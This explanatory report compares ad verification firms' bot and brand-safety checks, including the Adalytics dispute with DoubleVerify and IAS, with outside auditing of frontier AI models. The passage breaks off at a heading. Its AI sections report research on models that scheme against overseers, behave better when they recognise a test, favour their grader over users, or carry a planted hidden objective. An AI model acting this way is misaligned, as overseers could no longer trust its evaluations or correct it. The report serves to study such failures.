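# What the ad verification industry reveals about third-party AI safety auditing markets

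## What ad verification firms and AI auditors do

Ad verification firms check whether online ads ran as the buyer and seller agreed. A company that pays for a million showings of an ad wants to know that it reached people rather than bots, that it appeared on their screens, and that the page around it would not embarrass the brand. In AI auditing, a much younger activity, outsiders examine the most capable AI models and the companies that build them to find out whether the models are dangerous and whether the companies do what they claim. Verification firms have sold their checks since about 2008 and have spent much of that time in dispute with platforms and critics over what the checks are worth. Their record suggests problems that a market in AI audits may also face.

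### The path of one ad

Suppose a car maker wants to reach people who read about travel. It hires a media agency, which plans the campaign and enters the budget, audience and any restrictions into a demand-side platform (DSP), software that bids for advertising space automatically. A newspaper offers its space through supply-side platforms (SSPs), which run the auctions.

*Appendix M* of the UK competition regulator's 2020 study of digital advertising describes what happens when a reader opens one of the newspaper's pages. Several SSPs receive a request for an ad and pass it on to many DSPs. Each DSP compares the opportunity with all its customers' campaigns and sends back bids. The SSPs rank the bids and forward the winners to the newspaper's ad server, a program that compares them with any deals the paper has made directly with advertisers and then picks an ad. The car maker's ad loads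 in the reader's browser, though nobody at the car maker or the agency has looked at the page. This single showing of an ad is called an impression, and it is the unit in which advertisers buy most online advertising.

A verification firm can check an ad placement before the DSP bids on it, using a pre-bid filter. Google's *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification*, a help page for Google's own DSP, describes one such filter. The DSP uses the page's web address to look up its rating from Integral Ad Science (IAS), a verification firm. If the address is new, the DSP sends it to IAS, which typically returns a rating within 24 hours. The DSP does not bid until it has the rating. Because IAS rates pages in advance, a rating can be out of date if the page has changed since IAS read it.

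Pre-bid filters against bots use a similar lookup. The Media Rating Council (MRC), the US industry body that accredits audience and ad measurement, described them in *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), a reply to a critic who had found ads reaching bots. The verification firms DoubleVerify and HUMAN Security supply files or databases of internet addresses, browser descriptions and device identifiers that they have already observed in non-human traffic. The DSP or SSP decides whether to consult these, which identifiers to compare, and what to do about a match, so neither verification firm decides whether to serve the ad.

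The other main check, the post-serve check, happens after the ad is delivered. The ad carries a tag, a small piece of code from the verification firm, which runs in the reader's browser. Such code lets the firm identify the page where the ad landed and the internet address of the browser that loaded it, according to the *Guidelines for the Conduct of Ad Verification* (2012), which the Media Rating Council (MRC) drew up with the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association for online advertising. The firm can then remove bad impressions from the count, and the advertiser can use the corrected count to question the bill. A DoubleVerify client can also set the system to withhold the ad from an unsuitable page at this stage, although the auction is over by then.

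Tags cannot always detect the content around an ad. Many ads load inside a frame, a sort of window within the page, which can limit what code inside it can detect. The 2012 guidelines use the term "see through rate" for how often a verification firm can observe the content it is meant to evaluate.

### What the firms check for

Invalid traffic is ad activity that should not count because no person with a real interest was behind it. The Media Rating Council's (MRC) *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) divides it by how hard it is to detect. Firms can identify general invalid traffic, such as web crawlers that declare themselves or visits from known data centres, with lists and routine checks. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes deeper analysis. It includes malware that browses from hijacked computers, workers paid to click on ads, websites that impersonate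 better ones, and ads stacked invisibly beneath other ads. The MRC avoids the word "fraud" because much of this traffic is innocent. A robot that archives web pages, for example, does not steal anything, but advertisers have no reason to pay to reach it.

An ad counts as viewable if enough of it was on screen for long enough that a person could have seen it, even if nobody noticed it.

Brand safety means keeping ads away from content that would harm any brand, and brand suitability means keeping them away from content that a particular brand does not want. In the scheme on Google's help page, IAS rates alcohol, tobacco and swimsuits as "moderate risk", which most brands generally accept. A brewer and a toy maker would presumably want to avoid different content, and verification firms sell tools that let them do so. DoubleVerify's *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 100 categories that a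 client can choose to avoid, including natural disasters and politics.

These questions differ in kind. Whether a human was present has a true answer, even if it is hard to get. Viewability depends on a threshold that the industry had to agree on, and suitability depends on the advertiser. A firm's answers may be dependable on one question and open to dispute on another.

DoubleVerify, founded in 2008, sells all of these checks. For 2025 it reported revenue of $748 million, more than 2,500 customers and 9.5 trillion ads measured, which works out at about eight cents of revenue per thousand ads. The audience-measurement company Nielsen completed its purchase of DoubleVerify on 30 November (Nielsen, 2026). Its closest rival, IAS, offers much the same range. HUMAN Security specialises in detecting bots and sells its pre-bid service mainly to the DSPs and SSPs. Zefr mainly checks the suitability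 of videos and posts on social platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and TikTok.

### How the trade arose

The first customers were agencies that wanted to check whether they had received the advertising they ordered. AdExchanger's *Thinking About The Future Of Ad Verification*, a trade article from around 2010, describes agencies as happy with the new firms and the sellers of advertising as unhappy. Agencies were requiring ad networks, the brokers who resold space on many websites, to sign deals with the verification firms, and some networks saw the cost as a tax on their margins. The checks also raised false alarms and tended to come too late, after the ad had run in the wrong place.

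Verification firms sought outside approval almost at once. In ClickZ's *IAB Wants Audit of Ad Verification Systems*, Steve Sullivan of the IAB says that firms had asked for an audit but the MRC had no criteria for conducting one. Measurement companies that already submitted to MRC audits also wanted the newcomers to face the same scrutiny. The resulting 2012 guidelines set out accepted methods for checking a page's content, the reader's location, the ad's position, and its distance from competitors' ads, and for detecting fraud. They also established an audit of the verification firms themselves.

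In December 2014, the Association of National Advertisers and White Ops (later renamed HUMAN Security) published a study of 5.5 billion impressions bought by 36 companies, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. They projected that bots would cost advertisers $6.3 billion worldwide in 2015, a figure that verification firms could use to sell their services. White Ops sold bot detection, so it had an interest in a large figure. The MRC issued its first standard on invalid traffic in October 2015.

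Brand safety became front-page news in March 2017, when the British government suspended its advertising on YouTube after public-sector ads had run beside videos with homophobic and antisemitic messages. Fortune's *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017) lists Marks & Spencer, HSBC, McDonald's, the BBC and the UK branch of the agency group Havas among those that also stopped their ads. Google's head of European business apologised and promised simpler controls and safer default settings. The company had already said that users were uploading 400 hours of video every minute and that it did not always get things right. Advertisers could leave, but they could not watch that much video themselves. An outside firm would have needed Google's cooperation to do it for them, because YouTube is a closed platform, a service whose owner controls the data that a checker needs.

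### How outsiders check AI

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers test their own models before release. They check, for instance, whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its users. They publish some of the results in documents called system cards. A developer knows its model best, but it also picks the tests and is usually in a hurry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a model can launch on time.

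Some developers therefore let outside evaluators in. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for models that scheme, meaning they hide what they are doing from the people in charge of them. Governments have their own testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that these two bodies found safety problems before release, which the developers then dealt with. This is decent evidence that outsiders can catch problems insiders miss, at least where the developer has agreed to the test.

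Testing a model doesn't show how well its developer guards the model files, or whether the company runs a more dangerous version internally that no customer sees. An audit of company practices would cover such matters. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors read internal records, interview staff and inspect how the company trains its models, then judge its claims and conduct against stated standards. This is still largely a plan, although an Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it does so under a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and it has considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what the assessor may publish. Several of these writers work at METR, Apollo and other organisations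 that would have more work if auditing spread, which is a reason for caution about their case for audits, though less so about their description of current practice.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, found that people often use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. The distinctions are easiest to see with an example from each industry.

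| Term | Meaning | In advertising | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test or measurement of how something behaves | IAS measures how many of a campaign's ads were viewable | METR measures how long a task a model can complete |
| Audit | A systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria | Accountants test whether DoubleVerify filters out known bots as the MRC requires | An outside team examines whether a developer follows its own safety policy |
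| Certification | A statement that a product, person or organisation meets a standard | A website obtains a certificate for the way it counts ads | A company obtains a certificate for the way it manages AI risk |
| Accreditation | A formal finding that a checker's stated method meets a standard | The MRC accredits DoubleVerify's detection of invalid traffic | Brundage and colleagues propose a programme to accredit AI auditors |

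The everyday work of a verification firm is closer to AI evaluation than to AI auditing. DoubleVerify examines the advertising system's output, one impression at a time, and does not inspect how Google or a newspaper runs its business. The nearest thing to a full audit is the yearly examination of the verification firms' own code and controls, which independent accountants carry out on the MRC's behalf.

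### Why compare them

In both industries, a buyer depends on an automated system that it has no practical way to inspect. The car maker cannot follow its money through millions of auctions, and a hospital that licenses an AI model cannot find out for itself how the developer trained the model or what results the developer's tests produced. The seller knows far more and has an incentive to report good news. The buyer therefore relies on the findings of an outside specialist, who usually charges a fee. How much the buyer should rely on those findings depends partly on what Bogen calls the degree of independence: who chooses the systems to examine, who sets the questions, and who decides whether to publish the findings.

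Other industries have similar intermediaries, and Brundage and colleagues draw on several, including financial auditing and product testing. Advertising is unusual because its verifiers, like AI auditors, examine software that its owners can change at any time. Some companies own both ad platforms and AI models. Google sells YouTube's ads and trains frontier models, and OpenAI, which now carries ads in ChatGPT, announced in October 2026 that it was piloting suitability checks with DoubleVerify and IAS. Those checks cover where ads appear, not whether the model is safe.

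Large differences between the two industries limit which lessons carry over. A bad ad impression wastes a fraction of a cent or, at worst, embarrasses a brand, while AI auditors worry about failures such as cyberattacks and the theft of a dangerous model. An advertiser that loses money to bots is also the verification firm's customer, so it can complain, demand a refund or hire another firm. Much of the harm from a faulty AI model would fall on people who never bought it and have no contract with the developer or the auditor. DoubleVerify can misjudge a great many ads and still give a useful picture of a campaign, and no customer accounts for more than a tenth of its revenue. An AI auditor has only a few frontier developers to examine, so it has time to study each one closely, but one wrong verdict could be serious and losing one client could be ruinous.

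## How ads are measured, and the dispute over bots

Verification firms sort trillions of ad impressions a year into valid and invalid, much of it by checking them against lists. In March 2025 Adalytics, a company that analyses campaigns for advertisers, reported that ads had been reaching bots for years, including one that identifies itself as a bot and appears on the industry's own list. The verification firms replied that they had detected the bots afterwards and removed those impressions from the count. The two claims are partly compatible, because an ad can reach a bot before the impression is removed from the count.

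### How a firm classifies an impression

When an ad loads, the verification firm's tag records the event in the reader's browser and sends the record to the firm. The Media Rating Council (MRC) lists the fields the record should contain where possible. They include the time, the page's address, the device's type and internet address, and the user agent, a line of text that a browser sends to every website to identify itself. A typical user agent describes a version of Chrome running on Windows. Well-behaved bots identify themselves as bots in this line.

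The firm compares the user agent with a list of genuine browsers and a list of known robots, both from the IAB Tech Lab, the IAB's technical body. An impression counts as valid only if its user agent matches an entry on the browser list and none on the robot list.

Firms also check the internet address that traffic comes from. People mostly browse from homes, offices and phones, while many bots run on rented servers in data centres. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry body, publishes a list of data-centre addresses from which it expects no human traffic. The MRC also requires firms to filter addresses at Amazon, Google and Microsoft that consistently produce invalid traffic. A firm can't reject every data-centre address, because some people reach the web through one. Anyone who uses a virtual private network (VPN), which replaces the user's address with another, may look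 like a bot on this check alone.

These lookups, with a few other fixed rules, catch general invalid traffic. For instance, if a browser cannot display images, nobody can have seen the ad. To find sophisticated bots, the firm has to combine many signals and look for patterns across visits, which can take too long to do while the page loads. The MRC also expects firms to wait after detecting these bots before removing them from the totals, so that the bots' operators cannot work out what gave them away. When a firm develops a new filter, it generally has to recheck at least the previous 14 days of data.

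Some records arrive incomplete. In an example from the MRC, a campaign has 100 impressions, and a firm receives full information on 80 and enough partial information to judge another 5. It has too little information, or none, on the other 15. The firm must report a "decision rate" of 85% and treat the 15 as unknown rather than assume they were human.

A firm can also check only a sample of impressions. The MRC permits this if the firm can show that sampling works as well as checking every impression, tells its customers, and reports the sampling error. Simple schemes such as checking every tenth ad are a bad idea because a bot operator could discover the pattern. Advertisers sometimes create a sample without telling the firm by putting the tag on only part of a campaign.

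Viewability is measured after this filtering, since a bot can keep an ad on screen with nobody watching. Under the MRC's viewability guidelines, an ordinary display ad is viewable if at least half its pixels are on screen for one continuous second. For display ads of 242,500 pixels or more, such as a 970 by 250 banner, 30% of the pixels is enough. A video ad needs half its pixels on screen for two continuous seconds.

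### Why two meters disagree

Two firms can follow all these rules and report different numbers for the same campaign. One may have a newer list of data-centre addresses, or receive a user agent that the other does not. Privacy restrictions can remove some of the fields, a problem the Media Rating Council's *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (2024) address. Firms also use different proprietary methods to find sophisticated bots, and require different amounts of evidence before they call a visitor a bot.

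Suppose two firms measure the same 1,000 ads, of which 40 reached bots. The first has enough information to judge 850 of the ads and finds that 17 reached bots, so it reports an invalid rate of 2%. The second judges all 1,000, finds that 35 reached bots, and reports 3.5%. An advertiser who compares only the percentages may conclude that the second firm measured a worse campaign.

The MRC generally treats a difference of more than 5% in the affected figure as material. It expects buyers, sellers and measurement firms to compare their records. If they still disagree, the MRC can step in, but its view is not binding. This procedure covers only disputes between accredited services. Adalytics is not accredited, so there was no agreed way to resolve its disagreement with the verification firms.

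Nobody claims to catch all invalid traffic. Google tells publishers that it is unlikely to identify all of it, because it cannot always know who a user is or what the user intends.

### What Adalytics found

Testing a bot detector requires cases in which the tester already knows whether the visitor was a bot. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published on 28 March 2025, uses page-visit records from the operators of three bots. The records span more than seven years and more than two million websites. Every recorded visit came from a bot, so every ad served during those visits went to a bot.

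Much of the later argument was about which of the three bots identify themselves as bots. HTTP Archive, a project that studies how websites are built, loads millions of pages a month from Google's data centres. Its user agent contains a marker that has been on the IAB Tech Lab's robot list since 2013. URLScan.io, a security service, visits web addresses that its users suspect are malicious, and it usually looks like an ordinary Chrome browser. The third bot belongs to a company that Adalytics agreed not to name. It visits about seven million websites a month, does not identify itself as a bot, and sometimes uses home internet addresses. None of the three exists to make money from ads.

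The records contained ads from thousands of organisations, including the US Navy, Procter & Gamble and several state governments. Some carried code that seemed to show the advertiser paying for a pre-bid filter from DoubleVerify or IAS.

Adalytics could learn more about IAS, because outsiders can read some of IAS's labels. IAS sells publishers a tool that labels a visitor as valid or invalid, and the label passes through the visitor's browser. A bot that records everything therefore records its own label.

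| Bot | Declares itself? | Period | How often IAS's tool labelled it human |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive | Yes | 2022–2024 | 16% |
| URLScan.io | Usually not | 2019–2024 | 77% |

The URLScan figure comes from visits to more than 1,200 websites. For HTTP Archive, the report's summary gives 17%, not 16%.

The lower number is more worrying because a firm can identify HTTP Archive's bot by checking its user agent against a list, whereas URLScan's bot is built to look like a person. HTTP Archive's bot visited the Washington Post's site every month from January 2022 to August 2024, and Adalytics reports that IAS's tool labelled it human in 22 of those 32 months.

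Some of the labels were inconsistent. During one URLScan visit to a Swiss website in March 2022, the page called the IAS tool 57 times, and the tool labelled the visitor a bot 40 times and a human 17 times. Correct labels did not always stop ads from loading. In April 2023 the tool identified URLScan's bot on Tripadvisor's Singapore site, but an Air New Zealand ad loaded anyway. The ad's code referred to an IAS filter for suspicious activity.

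By contrast, Reuters, the Wall Street Journal and several Arena Group sites blocked Adalytics and showed no ads when it visited with HTTP Archive's user agent, which declares itself a bot. Blocking declared bots is evidently practical for publishers that want to do it. The Arena Group told Adalytics that bots usually account for 25–30% of its page visits.

Adalytics reports that some clients' log files and invoices suggested they had paid for ads shown to declared bots. It makes no claim about how many ads reached bots across the industry or who was at fault. Adalytics sells its services to advertisers, so it has something to gain from doubts about the verification firms. DoubleVerify later sued it for defamation over the report.

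### How the verification firms replied

DoubleVerify (2025) responded on the day of publication that an advertiser does not necessarily pay for an ad that reaches a bot. It said that if the pre-bid filter misses the bot, the post-serve check finds it and DoubleVerify removes the impression from the billable count. Ten days later, DoubleVerify (2025) published its review of 115 examples from the report. It found no sign of its own tags in 62 and no longer had the data for 10. It said its post-serve check had correctly identified the bot in the remaining 43.

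DoubleVerify also showed that Adalytics had inferred too much from the code in the ads. The labels that seemed to show a charge for DoubleVerify's filter came from DSPs, and in at least one case the advertiser had neither switched on the filter nor paid for it. All 27 examples from 2024 involved test conditions or other settings that had turned pre-bid filtering off. More than 90% of the examples came from URLScan, whose chief executive confirmed that its bot does not declare itself. AdExchanger's *Adalytics*, a news report on the study, at first described the bot as self-declaring and had to be corrected.

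These are good objections to the examples, but they don't explain how IAS labelled HTTP Archive. The perfect score on the 43 examples is also based on DoubleVerify's own records, which outsiders have not seen.

The Media Rating Council's rules support DoubleVerify's account of how the system should work. In its reply to Adalytics, the council said it requires post-serve filtering of known bots but not pre-bid filtering. It also urges caution about blocking bots before an ad loads, because the operator of a blocked bot can experiment until the bot gets through. Google gave AdExchanger a similar reason for sometimes letting ads load for suspected bots.

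Even after a count is corrected, the advertiser still has to claim a refund from its DSP. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage that DoubleVerify quotes, reported that ad buyers rarely seek refunds because verification firms report so few bots. If a firm misses a bot both before and after the ad loads, the advertiser has no basis for a claim. A low reported rate could mean that there were few bots or that the firm missed many.

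The allegations against Integral Ad Science (IAS) were harder to rebut. In *IAS's Multi-Tiered Approach to Combatting Ad Fraud* (2025), IAS objected that Adalytics had examined its publisher tag, which by design does not block ads, rather than the tag it sells to advertisers. In a later point-by-point reply, IAS said it had classified URLScan's visits as general invalid traffic, sophisticated invalid traffic or "reduced value inventory", a category for traffic that may not serve the advertiser's interests. It said it waits for enough suspicious impressions before confirming fraud, to avoid excluding real people. On the contradictory labels, it said that outsiders could not read its final decisions.

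That is a reasonable defence of the 77%, because an undeclared bot looks like a person at first and a later decision may correct an early label. On the 16%, IAS said only that it had flagged HTTP Archive's traffic as general invalid traffic, which does not explain why its tool had given publishers a different result.

### Explanations from inside the industry

AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* cites more than a dozen industry sources, most of them anonymous, on what might have happened. One possibility was that the filters never received the user agent. An SSP does not have to include it when offering an ad space for auction, and one source said that The Trade Desk, a large DSP, had no function for filtering on it in real time. This could explain why pre-bid filters missed declared bots. It does not explain the labels from IAS's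 publisher tool well, because that tool runs on the page itself and, as a former IAS employee pointed out, a browser sends its user agent with every network request.

Another former employee had seen IAS run its bot-detection code on only half of impressions. The MRC says none of the services it accredits for detecting invalid traffic uses sampling. Both statements could be true, because IAS's publisher tool and pre-bid filter had no MRC accreditation at the time.

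Outdated address tables may also have played a part. Adalytics describes a Hershey's ad that reached a URLScan bot in an Australian data centre, apparently because the ad platforms mistook the bot's location for Delaware. Its internet address had last belonged to an American location nearly three years earlier. Some sources thought firms were reluctant to block data-centre addresses for fear of excluding VPN users. Others suggested firms let some bots through on purpose, to study them and train detection models.

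A bot-detection specialist rejected most of this in the case of HTTP Archive. Its bot never shares an address with VPN users, and a firm that has identified it once should recognise every later visit. The specialist thought neither sampling nor training could explain inconsistent results over three years, and called them a detection failure. That seems the most likely explanation for the 16% unless IAS can show that it later corrected those labels.

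In a smaller test of the same kind, DoubleVerify's tool labelled URLScan's bots human 21% of the time on one publisher's sites, the publisher told AdExchanger. DoubleVerify had not seen the full study, but argued that catching about 80% of undeclared bots was a strong result. It quoted the bot researcher Antoine Vastel, who warned that a stricter filter would turn away real readers.

### From single misses to a miss rate

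Suppose bots make 20,000 ad requests in a month, and a pre-bid filter stops 99% of them, so the other 200 receive ads. An observer who collects ads from bots' records could document all 200, each with a screenshot and the advertiser's name. A much worse filter could produce the same collection if it faced fewer bots.

| Bot requests | Share stopped | Requests stopped | Ads that reach bots |
|---|---|---|---|
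| 20,000 | 99% | 19,800 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 | 200 |
| 400 | 50% | 200 | 200 |

The observer sees only the last column. Those 200 ads prove that the filter misses some bots, but the observer can't tell whether the miss rate is 1% or 50%.

Most of Adalytics' evidence has this limit, but the IAS percentages do not, because the bots recorded the tool's label whether it was right or wrong, which gave Adalytics a total to divide by. The percentages are therefore miss rates for one tool on two bots. They may not hold for other bots, websites outside the sample, or the filter IAS sells to advertisers.

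DoubleVerify reports a success rate of "over 99%" for its pre-bid filter on one DSP that cannot look up user agents, but does not say what this is a percentage of. Stopping over 99% of bot requests would be impressive. But if the figure is the share of ads that avoid known bots, it would be over 99% even without a filter, because DoubleVerify estimates that general invalid traffic from declared bots and known data centres makes up well below 1% of automated ad buying.

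DoubleVerify estimates that declared bots receive less than 0.03% of ads when its filter is on. Out of a trillion ads, that could be up to 300 million. The Journal's report of tens of millions of ads served to bots over seven years is therefore compatible with a filter that stops nearly all such ads.

A test that uses only bots also can't detect false alarms, so a filter that rejected every visitor would get a perfect score. Suppose the 20,000 bot requests arrive alongside 980,000 from people, and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of the human requests. It would block 4,900 of them along with 19,800 bot requests, so about a fifth of the blocked requests would come from people. IAS and Vastel had these false alarms in mind.

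Adalytics, the verification firms and the ad platforms each hold some of the records needed to settle the dispute.

| Question | Records needed | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Was the visitor a bot? | The bot's log, with times and internet addresses | Adalytics and the bots' operators |
| How many bot requests did the filter stop? | All requests, including those that led to no ad | DSPs and SSPs |
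| Was the filter on? | The campaign's settings at that moment | The advertiser, its DSP and the verification firm |
| How did the firm classify the visit? | Every label, including later corrections | The verification firm |
| Did the advertiser pay? | Invoices and credits | The advertiser, its agency and the DSP |
| How many people did the filter stop? | Requests from people whose identity is certain | Publishers, for some logged-in readers |

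Adalytics would need the requests that produced no ad, which its method cannot reveal. DoubleVerify would need to let an outsider inspect its labels for the 43 examples and the corresponding bills. IAS would need to disclose its final decisions on HTTP Archive's visits. Adalytics could help by naming its third bot, since the MRC and DoubleVerify cannot check visits from a bot they cannot identify. The MRC did not test each example itself, but it encouraged the firms to tell their clients, and perhaps the public, how they had classified the examples.

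### Measurement error in AI evaluation

An AI evaluation also sorts cases into categories, usually passes and failures, and it can sort them wrongly. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of programming ability, gives a model real bugs from software projects and runs automated tests on its repairs. Human engineers had screened the problems for fairness. Even so, OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a page by the research institute Epoch AI. Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs, and models had seen some of the problems during training. A model's score may therefore be too low because of bad tests or too high because of leaked problems.

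Evaluators can also get different results from what looks like the same test. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the public release of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The set of problems had changed, and the released model differed from the earlier one. OpenAI may also have allowed more computing time or used better supporting software. The two scores could both be correct, and as with the two firms that measured 1,000 ads, a reader needs to know the test conditions before comparing them.

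A harder problem is that a model may notice it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will seem better behaved than it is. Bot operators also adapt to being checked, which is why the MRC worries about revealing detection methods, but they have to learn from one attempt to the next, while a model can adjust during the evaluation.

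Training may encourage AI models to please whoever is grading them. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) reports an experiment on versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions sided with the grader more often. The experiment covers one run of one model, but it gives evaluators a reason to worry that a good score reflects skill at pleasing the evaluator. A publisher could do something similar by designing its pages to keep each ad on screen for just over a second.

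The difference between a miss and a miss rate also matters in AI safety testing. An outside tester who gets a model to give 20 dangerous answers has proved that its safeguards can fail, but not how often they do. A developer that reports blocking 99% of dangerous requests has measured a rate, but on requests it chose itself. Even if a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handled 10 million such requests would fail 30,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

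### What could serve as ground truth

In advertising, a neutral tester could mix visits from its own bots with visits from people who had agreed to take part, and ask the verification firms to classify them all without knowing which were which. That would measure both misses and false alarms. Shailin Dhar, an ad fraud researcher, ran a partial version in 2016 by buying a website, installing several firms' tags and paying a supplier for bot traffic. According to Dhar's results, which Adalytics cites, IAS identified 17% of the bots. Testers can include only bots they can build or buy, so a good result would not guarantee that a firm could catch the newest ones.

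Valid impressions may also become harder to define. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) reports HUMAN Security's finding that monthly traffic from AI systems nearly tripled during 2025. Most of that traffic came from crawlers that gather training data, and no advertiser wants to reach those crawlers. But some AI agents now browse on behalf of people who may want to buy something, and the industry will have to decide whether an ad shown to such an agent should count.

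For AI models, the ground truth depends on the question. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, and experienced programmers can review a repair that an automated test has rejected. There is no ready ground truth for whether a model has hidden aims, but researchers can create it by planting an aim and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a concealed goal and gave it to four teams without telling them the goal. Three of the teams found it. The exercise tests auditors much as a known bot tests a verification firm, and it has the same weakness, since a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training.

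## Keyword blocking and the cost of false alarms

Tools that keep ads away from unsuitable content can let an ad run on a page the advertiser wanted to avoid, or block it from a harmless one. News publishers lose money when harmless pages go without ads, and they mostly blame keyword blocklists, which stop an ad from appearing on any page that contains a listed word.

### How a blocklist works

The software checks the page's address or text against the list and blocks the ad if it finds a single match, whatever the word means on that page. An article about the filming of *The Devil Wears Prada 2* would have lost ads because its address contained "shot", according to AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters' Brand-Safe Stories*. Some lists also match parts of words. In CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019), the magazine publisher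 Hearst complains that lists regularly flag the Duchess of Sussex because her title contains "sex".

The advertiser or its media agency decides which words to avoid, and the verification firm supplies software that looks for them. Publishers often cooperate, as the Financial Times does by letting buyers use their own keyword lists.

Keyword blocklists grow because people add words after each alarming event and rarely remove them. During the 2024 Olympics, many blocklists still contained "Paris". Tobitt (2024), in *Advertising blocklists unfairly targeted coverage from Olympics and Euros*, traced the word to the 2015 terror attacks, while Phil Andraos, who runs Reuters' digital business, told AdExchanger that it dated from the 2019 Notre-Dame fire. Each explanation may be true of different advertisers.

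In 2019 CHEQ, a verification firm, said the longest keyword blocklists had about 3,000 words. One large advertiser now blocks more than 34,000 words in 22 languages, according to The Media Leader's *Newsworks revives Back Don't Block campaign as keyword blocklist fears rise*. The figure comes from Newsworks, a trade body for British news publishers, which did not name the advertiser.

Verification firms now also sell classifiers designed to identify what a page is about. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the firm collects a page's text and title, then uses language models and fixed rules to rate the page's level of risk in categories such as violence or drugs. A DSP looks up these ratings before it bids. A good classifier can distinguish an article about a film shoot from one about a gun attack. Classifiers also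 give the verification firm a larger part in the decision. The advertiser still chooses which categories and risk levels to avoid, but the firm judges whether a page belongs in them.

IAS would rather its clients used its classifier, but its chief product officer told AdExchanger that the company still offers keyword blocking because clients need to have a choice.

### How much harmless content the tools block

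Several companies have counted how many pages a typical blocklist would catch. CHEQ's *Brand Safety Blocklist Report* covers news from a single day, 18 July 2019. Mantis, a classifier business owned by the British publisher Reach, studied sports coverage. Its results appear in an article for Reach by Black (2024) and in ExchangeWire's *Agencies Missing Out on Half of Super Bowl Ad Inventory* (2025). IAS and Reuters tested Reuters' own pages in 2025.

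| Tester | Pages | Share caught by keyword lists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHEQ | Neutral or positive stories on 15 news sites | 57% | CHEQ |
| Mantis | Coverage of the Euro 2024 football tournament | 45% | Black |
| Mantis | 416 articles about the 2025 Super Bowl | 47% | ExchangeWire |
| IAS and Reuters | Reuters news pages that IAS's classifier had cleared | 54% | AdExchanger |
| IAS and Reuters | Reuters lifestyle pages that IAS's classifier had cleared | 4% | AdExchanger |

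CHEQ, Mantis and IAS all sell an alternative to the blocklist. Mantis and IAS also used their own classifiers to decide which pages were harmless, so every disagreement between list and classifier counted as the list's mistake. Even so, Mantis's classifier flagged only 4% of the Super Bowl articles as unsafe, and it would have to be wrong very often to explain the gap between 4% and 47%.

These are counts of pages, and some pages carry far more ads than others. The lifestyle pages that would have triggered a list made up 4% of the pages tested but 13.5% of that section's ad impressions. IAS and Reuters did not run actual campaigns, so they did not measure how many ads the lists blocked.

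IAS also told AdExchanger that keyword blocking alone stops just 0.25% of the impressions on its platform. This is compatible with the 54%, which is the share of Reuters' suitable news pages that a typical blocklist would close to an advertiser. The 0.25% covers every kind of site and includes campaigns with no blocklist. It is unclear how many advertisers have a typical list. IAS thinks many use keyword blocking in some limited form, but Andraos thinks most use extensive lists.

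Classifiers make mistakes of their own. Smith and colleagues collected ratings of 3,219 articles on 51 news sites from DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle, which was then another large supplier. Of these articles, 44% were flagged by at least one firm. When exactly two firms rated an article, they disagreed 23% of the time. All three rated 89 articles, all from Forbes, and failed to agree on 42% of them.

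Firms that flag few articles will often agree by chance, so the researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. The usual minimum is 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Alpha was 0.42 for IAS and Oracle and 0.19 for IAS and DoubleVerify, though the second figure is based on only 94 articles.

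Some of this disagreement arises because the firms' ratings measure different things. IAS rated articles in 29 categories and Oracle in 10. IAS usually gives no overall verdict, so the researchers counted an article as unsafe if IAS had flagged it in any category, even as low risk. An advertiser with looser settings would have accepted many of these articles.

But the firms also disagreed within matching categories. IAS and Oracle disagreed on 27 of the 31 articles that either had flagged for hate speech. Some ratings are hard to explain. IAS rated an article about an update to Samsung phones as high risk for drugs. DoubleVerify did not apply its death or injury flag to an article reporting that exploding pagers had killed nine people and injured 2,750.

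There is no agreed set of correct answers for such pages, so the study measures consistency and cannot rank the firms by accuracy. The US National Science Foundation and private foundations funded the study. One author works for DeepSee.io, an advertising analysis company.

### What blocking costs publishers

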